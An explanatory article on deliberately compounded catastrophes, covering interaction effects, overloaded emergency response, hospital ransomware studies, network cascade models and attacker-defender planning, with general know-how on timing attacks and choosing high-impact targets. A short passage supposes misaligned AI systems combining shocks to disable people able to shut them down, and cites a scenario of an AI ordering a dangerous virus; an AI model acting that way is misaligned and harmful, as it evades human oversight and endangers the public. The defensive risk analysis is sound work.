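# Deliberately compounded catastrophes and the exploitation of cascading failures

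## What it means to compound a catastrophe deliberately

Deliberately compounding a catastrophe means timing or combining damaging events so that they do more harm together than they would separately. For example, if someone attacks a city's electricity supply on a mild day, residents lose light, lifts and phone signal until engineers finish the repair. In a cold spell, the same attack also cuts off their heating, and frozen ground can slow the repair.

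In September 2025 a fire on high-voltage pylons disrupted Berlin's power supply for three days, according to ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Το μεγαλύτερο blackout των τελευταίων 25 ετών στο Βερολίνο* (2026). On 3 January 2026, in snow and frost, an arson attack cut off about 45,000 homes and more than 2,000 businesses. Tanno, Shukla and Kappeler (2026), in *Thousands of Berliners lost power for days after climate activists struck*, report that this outage lasted more than four days, with nights of −10 °C and five hospitals on emergency generators. An 83-year-old woman died during it, though the police gave no details of how. Many homes had neither heating nor hot water, and CBS News' *Berlin mayor calls left-wing arson attack behind massive power outage terrorism* describes technicians struggling to replace cables in frozen soil. The two outages are only roughly comparable because the January attack hit more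 people and damaged different equipment, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the cold.

It is also unclear whether the attackers timed the fire to coincide with the cold. The Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group"), a left-wing extremist group, claimed the January attack in a letter that, according to Tanno and colleagues, denied that outages were the goal. But CBS News quotes the group as wanting to "cut the juice to the ruling class", and ΤΑ ΝΕΑ cites a journalist who noted that the attackers had picked the holidays. Mandurino (2026), in *Tatverdächtige identifiziert*, reported in July that investigators had apparently identified suspects, but identifying them does not explain the timing of the fire.

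### Shocks, cascades and global catastrophes

A *shock* is an event, whether natural, accidental or deliberate, that damages a society or raises demand on its services. The Berlin fire and the frost were both shocks. Shocks that overlap in time or effect form a *compound disaster*, whether or not one caused the other. A *cascade* is a chain in which one failure causes the next, within one system or across several. The National Academies' *Resilience for Compounding and Cascading Events* (2022) describes the 2011 disaster in Japan as a classic cascade, in which an earthquake set off a tsunami that led to the reactor failure at Fukushima.

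Many disasters are both compound and cascading. In December 2017 a wildfire stripped hillsides in Santa Barbara County, California, and rain the next month caused mudslides that killed more than 20 people. The fire did not cause the rain, but the slides would not have happened without both. Berlin's outage was also both compound and cascading. The local district heating runs on electricity, as 24.hu's *Napokig nem lesz áram több mint 45 ezer berlini háztartásban* (2026) explains, so the heat failed along with the power during freezing weather.

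*Response capacity* means the people, equipment, stocks and decision-making available to contain a shock and repair its damage. Berlin had enough to restore power within days. But according to InternetUA's *Масштабний блекаут у Берліні визнали наслідком терористичного нападу* (2026), an expert commission on the attack concluded that the outage had exposed how unprepared the city was for anything larger, longer or "hybrid".

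*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) describes how the meaning of *systemic risk* has shifted. Early definitions referred to the failure of an entire system rather than some of its components, while later work stresses how connections can turn a small disruption into a large one. The paper's example is the container ship Ever Given, which blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021 and cost billions of dollars in lost trade.

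A *global catastrophe* is a worldwide disaster. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of at least 10% of the human population as a rough threshold. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations disaster risk office, calls that figure arbitrary and mentions a rival proposal of 25%. It puts the toll of COVID-19 at 6 to 20 million deaths, or around 0.1% of the world's population, so a catastrophe that killed 10% would be about a hundred times larger.

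### The interaction effect

The harm that comes from the combination itself has a simple measure, the *interaction effect*:

*I* = *L*(A,B) − *L*(A) − *L*(B)

*L*(A) is the loss if only shock A happens, *L*(B) the loss if only shock B happens, and *L*(A,B) the loss if both do. All three have to use the same unit, such as deaths or euros, cover the same period, and be measured against a world in which neither shock happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage alone causes a loss of 10, a cold spell alone causes a loss of 4, and the two together cause a loss of 30. Then *I* is 30 − 10 − 4 = 16, so more than half of the combined loss occurs only because the two shocks coincided.

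*I* is positive when one shock raises the need for something that the other takes away, as with heating in Berlin, or when one shock slows the repair of the other's damage. Some of this effect can be measured in money. RTL's *Mega-Blackout in Berlin kostet 900.000 Euro!* (2026) reports that the city refunded nearly €900,000 in hotel costs after residents fled cold flats. Far fewer would presumably have left home on a mild night.

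*I* is zero when the shocks do not affect each other. A flood and a distant factory fire that draw on different crews, supplies and budgets cause the same total harm as they would have caused separately.

*I* can also be negative. A flood cannot destroy a bridge that an earthquake has already brought down, and sometimes one shock partly cancels the other. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) gives the example of a nuclear winter that arrives during a period of intense global warming and leaves the average temperature more moderate. Because shocks that coincide do not always make each other worse, an adversary who wants a positive *I* has to know something about how the two interact.

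The formula needs care when A causes B, because the loss from A alone already includes the loss from B. This double counting is avoided if "A alone" means A prevented from causing B.

### What the adversary adds

Deliberate compounding means timing or combining shocks in order to get a positive *I*. The least demanding way is to exploit a shock that the adversary did not cause. The storm or the epidemic, B, is happening anyway, so the adversary is responsible for what the attack adds to it:

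*L*(A,B) − *L*(B) = *L*(A) + *I*

With the invented numbers above, an attack that does 10 units of harm on a mild day adds 26 in the cold. The attack is no larger, and the attacker may have no more money, skill or equipment. A weak adversary can therefore do more harm than its means suggest.

An adversary can instead cause several shocks itself. It then chooses their kind as well as their timing, and is responsible for the whole sum, *L*(A) + *L*(B) + *I*. But it must prepare and coordinate more than one attack, and each extra preparation adds a chance of failure or discovery.

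Triggering a cascade already latent in a system is different again, because a single act may be enough. The adversary causes the initial disruption and knows how it would spread, but the damage comes mostly from the system's own connections. The Ever Given's grounding was an accident, but its consequences were similarly out of proportion to the initial event. In such cases the amplification is already included in *L*(A), and the interaction effect may never enter the calculation.

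An attack can combine these. If the Berlin arsonists had waited for the frost, they would have exploited a shock they did not cause and also set off a cascade from electricity to heating.

### Research on shocks without an author

Most of these ideas come from research that has largely left out adversaries. The National Academies note that disaster studies have concentrated on natural hazards that strike vulnerable people and buildings. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, researchers on global catastrophe tend to study its drivers (AI, biotechnology, climate change, nuclear war) one at a time.

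In 2013, Baum and colleagues examined a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped, temperatures would climb back towards where they would have been without the particles, at about 2 °C per decade in the simulations they cite, ten times the rate of warming at the time. Any functioning society would have a strong reason to continue, but a collapse, after a pandemic or a nuclear war for instance, could destroy its ability to do so. The sudden warming would then reach people who had already lost their trade and were running out of fertiliser and fuel, and who might not know from one year to the next which crops would grow. Baum and colleagues argue that, in the worst case, nobody can rule out human extinction.

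In this scenario, the first shock removes the capacity that was holding the second one back. This is a precise mechanism for a positive *I*, but the size of *I* is uncertain. Baum and colleagues assume that the double catastrophe is worse than the same collapse in a world without geoengineering, but they acknowledge that this is open to question, because a society shielded from warming might be in better condition when the collapse begins. If the first shock is a nuclear war, ash from burning cities would cool the planet at first. The ash and the reflective particles would then both leave the atmosphere, so survivors would face a rapid fall in temperature followed by a rapid rise. In that case, the sign of *I* could depend on how many years one counts. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* records that researchers have also debated how serious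 and how manageable an abrupt stop to geoengineering would be.

The blogger Brennan (2019), in *Combination existential risks*, generalised the idea by way of animal extinctions, which often have several causes. The black-footed ferret, for one, suffered from habitat loss and from the decline of its prey, the prairie dog, to hunting and plague. Brennan distinguished three kinds of combination that could end humanity:

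- Several shocks wear the population down. A nuclear war spares only New Zealand, a pandemic and natural disasters follow there, and the remaining group becomes too small to sustain itself.
- One event brings on another that would not otherwise have happened. Climate change raises international tension, and the tension leads to a world war or to a race to build AI.
- Two events are both necessary. A misaligned AI system orders a dangerous virus from a laboratory, and the laboratory fails to recognise what it is making.

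In the terms above, the New Zealand story is a compound disaster and the climate story is a cascade. The laboratory story is the extreme case of interaction, in which *L*(A) and *L*(B) are both close to zero and nearly all the loss is *I*. It is also the only example in *Combination existential risks* in which someone intends the harm.

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer the fullest framework, explaining global catastrophic risk through hazards, the events that start the trouble; a system's vulnerability, which determines how large the resulting catastrophe is; amplification, by which the damage outgrows the hazard's direct impact; and latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. They count it as amplification when simultaneous hazards do more damage together than apart, so a positive *I* is one form of amplification. They also argue that vulnerability has grown because the world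 has become more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on technology that no single person fully understands. They illustrate the effect of interconnection with a borrowed image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but it also means that if they do fall, they all fall at once.

People appear in these accounts mostly as careless or self-interested producers of risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues discuss companies and states that create hazards in pursuit of profit and power, and they concede that a focus on systems can obscure human agency. Baum and colleagues briefly mention rogue actors who might provoke a nuclear war and, in a footnote, someone who opposes geoengineering on moral grounds, gains control of it and shuts it down. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts on 302 recognised hazards and identified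 ten that could escalate globally, partly because such hazards exceed established response capacity. The ten include armed conflict, alongside volcanic gases and harmful algal blooms. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page from ALLFED, an organisation that works on food supply after global disasters, uses a solar storm as its example.

Unlike a drought, an attack can be timed for when hospitals are already full. An estimate of total risk that treats shocks as independent will miss this. Research on shocks that nobody planned still helps explain how harm multiplies once two shocks coincide, but it is much less useful for estimating how often they will coincide when someone is trying to make that happen.

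### Who might try, and why

A state at war, or close to it, may want to wear down a rival's response capacity to force a concession or keep the rival occupied. 24.hu reports that Germany was already on heightened alert for sabotage of its infrastructure, including by foreign actors such as Russia, when the January fire broke out. But a worldwide catastrophe would also harm the attacking state's own population and trade, so most states have reason to stop far short of one.

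That restraint is weaker in the few terrorist groups that want society itself to collapse, because a failure that spreads beyond its first victims serves their aim. Most terrorist groups have narrower demands.

Criminals want leverage. A hospital in the middle of a disaster cannot wait a week for its computers, so an extortionist can demand a larger ransom. But the extortionist also needs a victim who can still pay and a currency that still has value, so it is hard to see why criminals would aim for a very large disaster, though they might contribute to one by miscalculation.

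AI systems acting against human interests are the least certain of the possible perpetrators. Such a system might combine shocks to disable or distract the people able to shut it down. Unlike a state, it might not be restrained by a human need for food, heat and medicine, though it would presumably still need electricity and working hardware. For now, the argument that AI could deliberately cause a compounded global catastrophe rests on scenarios like the one in *Combination existential risks*.

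Opportunistic cases, by contrast, are on record. Berlin's police received reports of burglaries during the blackout, according to Tanno and colleagues, which is a minor example of exploiting a shock, and the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system came during harsh winter weather. The National Academies describe possible scenarios in which "bad actors" use an existing disaster to launch a cyberattack on a hospital, a banking system or a port. A deliberately compounded global catastrophe remains hypothetical. No disaster of the past century, deliberate or not, has come near the 10% anchor, so any estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is has to rely on models and far smaller events.

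## How a second shock overloads the response to the first

Responders who could manage either of two shocks alone can be overwhelmed by both if the shocks require the same people and equipment. The second shock uses up whatever spare capacity the first one left, and cases that nobody can reach form a backlog. Some problems get worse before anyone reaches them, as when rain enters through a broken roof or a wound becomes infected, and the extra work slows recovery.

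### How a backlog grows and clears

An emergency service that can handle 100 cases a day could cope with a shock that brings 80 cases a day, or with another that brings 70. If the two coincide, 150 cases arrive each day and 50 go unhandled. If the loss is measured in unhandled cases, the interaction effect is 50 − 0 − 0 = 50 a day, so the whole loss comes from the combination.

Now suppose that the second shock also removes 30% of the service's capacity, for instance by flooding ambulance stations. The service can still cope with the second shock alone, because 70 cases arrive each day and it can handle exactly 70. With both shocks, 80 cases a day go unmet. Separate drills for each shock would not have revealed this, since the service would have passed both.

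After ten days the backlog stands at 500 cases in the first version and 800 in the second. The time it takes to clear depends on how much capacity new cases leave free:

| | Capacity stays at 100 | Capacity falls to 70, then returns to 100 after day ten | Capacity falls to 70 and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmet cases per day | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Backlog after ten days | 500 | 800 | 800 |
| Days to clear if both shocks then end | 5 | 8 | about 11.5 |
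| Days to clear if only the second shock ends | 25 | 40 | never |

In the bottom row, the first shock still brings 80 cases a day, so a fully working service has only 20 places a day for the backlog. If capacity stays at 70, the backlog grows by 10 cases a day even after the second shock ends. In the 25-day case, about 70% of all the waiting happens after the second shock has ended.

These figures assume that a case stays the same while it waits. If deterioration instead adds 5% to the backlog every day, a backlog of 400 grows by 20 cases a day, which is all the service's spare capacity. A smaller backlog shrinks once the second shock ends, but a larger one keeps growing even though the service is back at full strength. The backlog passes 400 on the seventh day if there are 50 unmet cases a day, and on the fifth if there are 80. At 50 a day, a six-day shock therefore causes a long delay,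 while a seven-day shock leaves a backlog that grows until outside help arrives or cases drop out of the queue, some because people have died.

### Why delays start before capacity runs out

Waiting times lengthen well before demand reaches capacity, because cases arrive irregularly. The simplest standard queue has one server, random arrivals and jobs of randomly varying length. In that queue, the mean time from a case's arrival to its completion is

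*W* = 1/(*μ* − *λ*)

where *λ* is the average number of arrivals a day and *μ* is the average number of cases the server can complete in a day of continuous work. Let *μ* be 100. At 50 arrivals a day, or 50% utilisation, *W* is 1/50 of a day, about 29 minutes. At 95 arrivals a day it is 1/5 of a day, or 4.8 hours. Arrivals have not quite doubled, but the delay has grown tenfold. The work itself takes about 14 minutes per case at either level, and the rest is waiting.

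The delay grows so fast because a server cannot save unused time from a quiet period for the next busy one. A server at 50% utilisation soon clears a cluster of arrivals, but at 95% the next cluster tends to arrive before the last has cleared. This is an argument for paying for reserve capacity even though it is usually idle.

Losing capacity has the same effect as gaining cases. If 80 cases arrive a day and a shock cuts *μ* from 100 to 85, *W* rises from 72 minutes to 4.8 hours with no extra cases. Once *λ* reaches *μ*, the formula no longer applies because the queue has no stable average and keeps growing, as in the ten-day example. Real hospitals have many beds and doctors who can share the work, so they can run fuller than this single server before delays become long, but their delays also climb steeply near the limit.

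### Evidence from hospitals

In May 2021 ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays, disrupted a health system in San Diego County for four weeks. The system's four hospitals handled about a quarter of the region's inpatients. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examined two emergency departments in a neighbouring system whose computers were working normally, comparing the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks of disruption and the four weeks after.

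Daily visits to the two departments rose by 15%, from 218 to 251. The median wait for a treatment room rose by 48%, from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left without being seen more than doubled, from 158 to 360. The queue formula would predict that a modest rise in demand causes a much larger rise in delay, but ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, so the extra patients may also have needed more care than usual. In the four weeks after the attacked system recovered, 260 patients still left the neighbouring departments without being seen.

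Some patients were apparently shielded by triage.

Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the median time from arrival to brain scan did not lengthen, which suggests that staff kept seeing the most urgent cases first and let others wait. Repeat visits within seven days did not rise significantly, so there is no sign that patients who left came back and added to demand, although they may have gone elsewhere. Because the study has no comparison region, its results could reflect some other change in San Diego that spring.

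*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), a larger study, examines deaths at 148 hospitals hit by ransomware. It links a database of attacks to records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. It compares patients who were in hospital when an attack began with patients who had gone home or died in the previous five weeks, then compares that difference with the same difference at hospitals not under attack. Using similar hospitals in the same state for comparison, Neprash and colleagues estimate that an attack raised in-hospital mortality by 1.27 percentage points, against an average of 3.74%. Using hospitals that were attacked later, they estimate a rise of 1.40 points, against an average of 3.64%. These are relative increases of 34–38%.

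An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found that patient numbers fell by 17–25% in the first week and ambulance arrivals by 26%. Clinical staffing did not change, so the hospitals had lost capacity even though they still had their staff. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, describes how this happens. For example, staff lost track of patients inside the building when bed-monitoring systems failed, and the loss of networked fridges limited the supply of blood products. The earlier draft also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so it is unclear how many of the in-hospital deaths the attacks only brought forward.

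McGlave and colleagues report that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and their published study found no significant rise in mortality at those hospitals. Spare capacity there seems to have contained the damage. A second shock that filled the nearby hospitals at the same time would remove that protection.

The length of the disruption probably matters too. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* reports that the ransomware infected 34 hospital trusts in England on 12 May 2017 and that a researcher stopped its spread that evening. Dameff and colleagues note that this analysis found no difference in mortality during the week of the attack.

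When demand rises instead, patients can also fare worse, as they did during COVID-19 surges. Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, studied 144,116 COVID-19 patients admitted between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, they calculated a surge index, the severity-weighted COVID-19 caseload relative to the hospital's pre-pandemic bed capacity. After adjusting for each patient's own risk, they found that the odds of dying or going to a hospice were 11% higher in hospital-months between the 50th and 75th percentiles of the index than in the less busy half, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th, and twice as high in the top 1%. They estimate that strain may have contributed to 5,868 deaths, nearly a quarter of the total (confidence interval 3,584 to 8,171).

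The same research group at the US National Institutes of Health later examined 620 hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021. CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths* reports that high caseloads were associated with lower survival in all four types of hospital, from those with one small intensive care unit to those with the most advanced life support. Sicker patients may explain part of this association. *Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates*, a study of more than 7,000 patients, found that people arrived sicker during the winter surge of 2020–21, and statistical adjustment may not fully account for such a difference.

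COVID-19 surges did not always raise mortality among patients with other illnesses. *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* found that surges in Ontario and Alberta had no significant effect on 30-day mortality for five other conditions, though they were associated with higher mortality among COVID-19 patients. In the United States, *Association Between the COVID-19 Pandemic and Insurance-Based Disparities in Mortality* found that surgical deaths rose more in hospitals with very high COVID-19 caseloads during the first wave, but only for urgent and emergency operations. A likely reason is that surgeons can postpone elective operations until there is room.

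Most of this evidence concerns one shock at a time. Estimating the interaction effect would require comparing attacks on full hospitals with attacks on quiet ones, but Neprash and colleagues average over both. Individual hospitals have faced a patient surge and a cyberattack together. GBH's *Cyberattacks on health care are increasing* (2023) reports that Johnson Memorial in Indiana was just coming out of a weeks-long surge of Delta cases when, on 1 October 2021, it discovered ransomware on its servers and a demand for $3 million in Bitcoin.

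### When recovery is unfinished

Outside hospitals, a backlog can last for years. Researchers call disasters *consecutive* when one strikes before people have recovered from the last. *Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Nepal, where monsoon rains damaged the roads after the 2015 Gorkha earthquake. Building materials arrived more slowly, and communities had to turn from rebuilding homes to dealing with the new damage. Flash floods in 2017 then did up to 300% more damage, in some cases, to buildings that the earthquake had weakened.

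A first disaster can also use up a system's backups with little noticeable effect. A city that has lost two of its three main roads may still receive supplies, but it now depends entirely on the third.

A second shock may force responders to stop work. Tropical Storm Grace halted the search for survivors of Haiti's August 2021 earthquake for several critical hours, and flash floods in New Mexico forced firefighting crews to evacuate in 2024. In wars, armed groups have also attacked epidemic responders. Over longer periods, skilled labour becomes scarce. *Recovery under consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, cites research showing that the Christchurch earthquakes of 2010 and 2011 worsened an existing shortage of construction skills in New Zealand. It also reports that repeated disasters aggravate depression and post-traumatic stress,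 presumably among local responders as well as the people they help.

Money also runs short. After floods in 2007, Mozambique began a programme to resettle 30,000 families on higher ground. More flooding in 2008 added 21,000 families and delayed the programme by several years. The two shocks can be far apart geographically. One modelling study that Buijs and colleagues describe found that cyclones in the Caribbean territories of EU countries, combined with earthquakes in Italy, could empty the EU's Solidarity Fund and leave too little for other disasters. Households can run short too. In the Philippines, families who had borrowed after Typhoon Haiyan in 2013 and a later drought had to borrow again after typhoons in 2015 and 2016.

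Trust is harder to measure. Schoonover, Aldrich and Hoyer (2025), in *Updating Mental Models of Risk*, describe how false claims that aid was being allocated for political reasons led to threats against aid workers after Hurricane Helene struck the south-eastern United States in September 2024. Some victims turned to local organisations, which responded but lacked the resources for a recovery on that scale. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 then further strained federal disaster resources that were already depleted. The two disasters competed for the same resources, but the distrust arose within a single disaster, and its effect on the next one is less clear.

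Sometimes the responses to two shocks conflict, because the measure that protects people from one exposes them to the other. The National Academies point out that evacuating people from a hurricane during the COVID-19 pandemic exposed them to infection, and that older people in a heatwave had to choose between a hot home and a cooling shelter where they might catch the virus. Extra staff can reduce such risks but cannot remove the conflict.

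### When the first shock helps

A first shock can also leave responders better able to handle a second. In the earlier example, the service can handle 100 cases a day, so a second shock that brings 120 would leave 20 unmet if it struck alone. But if it arrives late in the first shock, when help from neighbouring regions has raised capacity to 150 and the first shock's demand has fallen to 20, the service can handle all 140 cases. The interaction effect is therefore −20 cases a day.

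Experience can have a similar effect. *Surge effects and survival to hospital discharge in critical care patients* followed 620 COVID-19 patients in the intensive care units of 26 hospitals in the western United States from February to May 2020. Survival rose from 60.0% in the first two weeks to 67.6% in the last two, and the improvement remained after adjustment for patients' risk. The study covered one continuing shock, but staff would have known more about the disease by the time of a second wave.

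Overload remains dangerous even as doctors gain experience. Kadri and colleagues found that COVID-19 mortality fell over time at every level of the surge index, but surges were more strongly linked to deaths in June to August 2020 than in March to May. The link strengthened even though doctors were using more corticosteroids, which improve survival in severe cases.

Whether responders are reinforced or exhausted when a second shock hits depends partly on the time since the first. Outside help takes time to arrive and eventually leaves, while fatigue and debt build up. In a study of a wildfire during a pandemic, cited by Buijs and colleagues, the loss of access to medical care depended directly on the time between the two events.

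## How targeted failures spread through networks

A power grid, a telephone system or a set of trade routes is a *network*, a collection of points (*nodes*) joined by links. When part of a network fails, the harm depends on which part it is as well as its size. A storm can hit nodes of any importance, but an attacker can choose the ones whose loss will do the most damage.

### Random and targeted removal

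In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási simulated two kinds of network, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had about the same number of links. In the other, called *scale-free*, most nodes had only a few links while a few hubs had very many. They removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average length of the shortest route between pairs of remaining nodes.

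Removing 5% of the scale-free network's nodes at random left the average route between nodes the same length, because most of the lost nodes had few connections, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. In the more even network, which had no hubs, random and targeted removal had about the same effect.

With enough damage, a network breaks into small pieces. The scale-free network broke up once an attack had removed about 18% of its nodes, but it only shrank slowly when nodes were removed at random. The even network broke up at about 28% in both cases. Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet from the time, which had 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on route length, but removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it. A long record of harmless accidents is therefore weak evidence that a network would survive an attack.

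### How one overload causes another

In these simulations a node failed only if someone removed it. In a real network, the traffic that used a lost node moves elsewhere and can overload other nodes. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, proposed a simple model of this process:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load, *L*, is the number of routes that use it.
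2. Each node has a capacity *C* = (1 + *α*)*L*, where *L* is its load in the intact network and *α* is its spare capacity. If *α* is 0.2, a node can carry 20% more than its normal load.
3. One node fails, by accident or attack.
4. The remaining traffic takes the shortest routes still available, which changes the loads.
5. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails too. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until no node is overloaded.

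An invented network of nine nodes shows how this works. West and East each have two outlying nodes. The short route between West and East runs through Centre, and a longer one runs through Northwest and Northeast. In the table, a node's load includes the routes that start or end at it as well as those that pass through it, and *α* is 0.2.

| Node | Normal load | Capacity | Load after Centre fails |
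|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 17 | 20.4 | – |
| West, East | 22 each | 26.4 | 18 |
| Northwest, Northeast | 11 each | 13.2 | 19 |
| Four outlying nodes | 8 each | 9.6 | 7 |

When Centre fails, all traffic between west and east takes the detour. Northwest and Northeast each get a load of 19, which exceeds their capacity of 13.2, so both fail and the network splits into two groups of three. If a randomly chosen node fails instead, an average of seven nodes stay connected. Losing West leaves six connected, even though West carries more traffic than Centre, because West's outlying nodes are cut off and there is less traffic to reroute.

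The same network can show how two shocks combine. If every node has 80% spare capacity, the detour can carry 19.8 and survives the loss of Centre. A second shock, such as a heatwave, then cuts every node's capacity by a tenth. This alone disables nothing, since normal loads are well below the limit. But it lowers the detour's capacity to 17.8, so the detour collapses if Centre has also failed. If the loss is the number of nodes missing from the largest connected group, it is 1 for Centre's failure alone, 0 for the heatwave alone and 6 for the two together. The interaction effect is 6 − 1 − 0 = 5.

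Motter and Lai ran their model on much larger networks. In a scale-free network of about 5,000 nodes with *α* at 0.2, losing a single high-load node cut off more than 3,000 others, while losing a random node usually did little. Even when every node could carry twice its initial load (*α* = 1), an attack still cut off more than 20% of the nodes. A network in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascade even when *α* was only 0.05.

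They also tested a map of the western United States power grid. Removing one node with a very high load left less than half of the grid connected, even at *α* = 1, but removing a random node or one with many links did not set off a large cascade. This result depends on the false assumption that electricity follows the shortest route.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communications for their control systems, and communications need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this mutual dependence in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009). According to *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017), Italy's 2003 blackout prompted the model.

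In the model, each node in network A depends on one node in network B, and vice versa. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them. These losses cut off other nodes from the largest connected group in their network, and the model treats any node outside that group as failed. Its partner fails too, which may isolate more nodes in the partner's network. Failures pass back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

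The outcome has a compact form when the networks are very large and randomly linked. Let *p* be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage, *a* the average number of links per node and *S* the fraction of nodes still working at the end. Then:

Single network: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aS*))

Two coupled networks with the same *a*: *S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*aS*))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has at least one link to the working group. A node in a coupled pair needs such a link in both networks, so the bracket appears squared. For an average of four links per node, the equations give these results:

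| Nodes that survive the initial damage | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The single network declines gradually and stops working only when the share of nodes that survive the initial damage falls to 25%. The coupled networks collapse when that share falls to about 61%, and 31% of their nodes still work just before the collapse.

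Because of the square, coupled networks either keep a working group of at least 31% of nodes or lose everything. Suppose that only 1% of nodes still work and the initial damage was slight. Putting *S* = 0.01 into the right-hand side gives about 4% for the single network, so a small working group can sustain itself. For the coupled networks it gives about 0.15%, so a small group dies out.

The outcome is hard to predict near the threshold. Buldyrev and colleagues simulated several pairs of coupled networks, with 128,000 nodes in each network and initial damage almost exactly at the critical level. Some pairs kept a large working group of nodes, while others disintegrated. They also calculated that when damage is just past the threshold, losses nearly level off for a while before the final collapse. Dilmoney, Gross and Havlin (2025), in *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*,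 explain that each failing node at the critical point brings down one other on average, so the cascade continues without growing. Responders could mistake such a cascade for one coming under control.

Coupling also removes the protection that hubs give a network against random damage. In a single network, random damage usually misses the hubs because most nodes are minor. In a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with more unequal connections collapsed after less random damage. An adversary who can disrupt either network may therefore not need to find the hubs.

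The model probably exaggerates how abruptly real systems fail. It gives every node one partner and no backup, whereas the Berlin hospitals had emergency generators. Such backups delay the next failure until their fuel runs out, which gives repair crews time to prevent it.

Helbing (2013) applies the same reasoning to the world economy in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*. He uses *hyper-risk* to mean the danger that arises when different kinds of systems, such as energy, food, finance and communications, depend on one another. He argues that many disasters result from how people have connected these systems.

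In one of Helbing's simulations, failure spreads like an infection across a grid of 2,500 nodes, a few of which also have links to distant ones. Each healthy node adds one unit per time step to a shared repair budget, and each repair uses 80 units, so a fully healthy network can support about 31 repairs per step. As failure spreads, more nodes need repair and fewer contribute to the budget. Once the budget runs out, the failure spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that responders should try to stop a cascade at the very beginning, when it may not yet look dangerous.

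He also stresses that the same initial failure can lead to different outcomes, depending on chance and the state of the system. This makes prevention harder, but it also hinders attackers, because an attack that causes a collapse in one simulation may fail in the next.

### The attacker-defender model

None of these models includes a defender who responds. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006), in *Defending Critical Infrastructure*, describe a more general method, the *attacker-defender model*, in which the defender makes the best of whatever the attacker leaves. As a formula:

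max over *x* in *X* of [ min over *y* in *Y*(*x*) of *cy* ]

Here *x* is an attack plan and *X* is the set of plans that the attacker has the resources to carry out. The defender then chooses *y*, a way of running the system, from *Y*(*x*), the options that remain after the attack. The cost *cy* includes the harm from any demand the defender cannot meet. The inner part of the formula finds the defender's lowest-cost response to each attack, and the outer part finds the attack that makes this lowest cost as high as possible.

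Suppose one town needs 60 megawatts and has a single power line, while a second town needs 100 megawatts and has two lines, either of which can carry the full amount. If an attacker can disable only one line, the worst case is the loss of the first town's line, which cuts off 60 megawatts. If the attacker can disable two, the worst case is the loss of both lines to the second town, which cuts off 100 megawatts. Losing either of those two lines alone would cut off nothing, so the whole 100-megawatt loss is an interaction effect.

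A planner who ranked the three lines one at a time would put the second town's line last. Brown and colleagues warn that the best set of things to protect can change completely when the budget covers one more item. They compare this to a city placing its bomb-disposal trucks. The best place for a single truck is the centre, but if the city has two, both may belong somewhere else.

Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. There are more than 2.5 billion ways to choose five lines from 200, so researchers use optimisation methods that rule out most combinations without testing them.

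The model assumes that the attacker moves first, can predict perfectly how the defender will respond, and chooses the most damaging plan available. Brown and colleagues call the last two assumptions "strong but prudent", because an attacker who knew less could do no more harm. They add that public sources often supplied all the information needed in their exercises on real systems.

This argument holds for the attacker, but the model also assumes that the defender always finds the best response. Tired operators with faulty instruments might not, and the damage could then exceed the model's worst case. The defender may also underestimate how many targets the attacker can hit at once, so Brown and colleagues recommend solving the model for a range of attacker resources.

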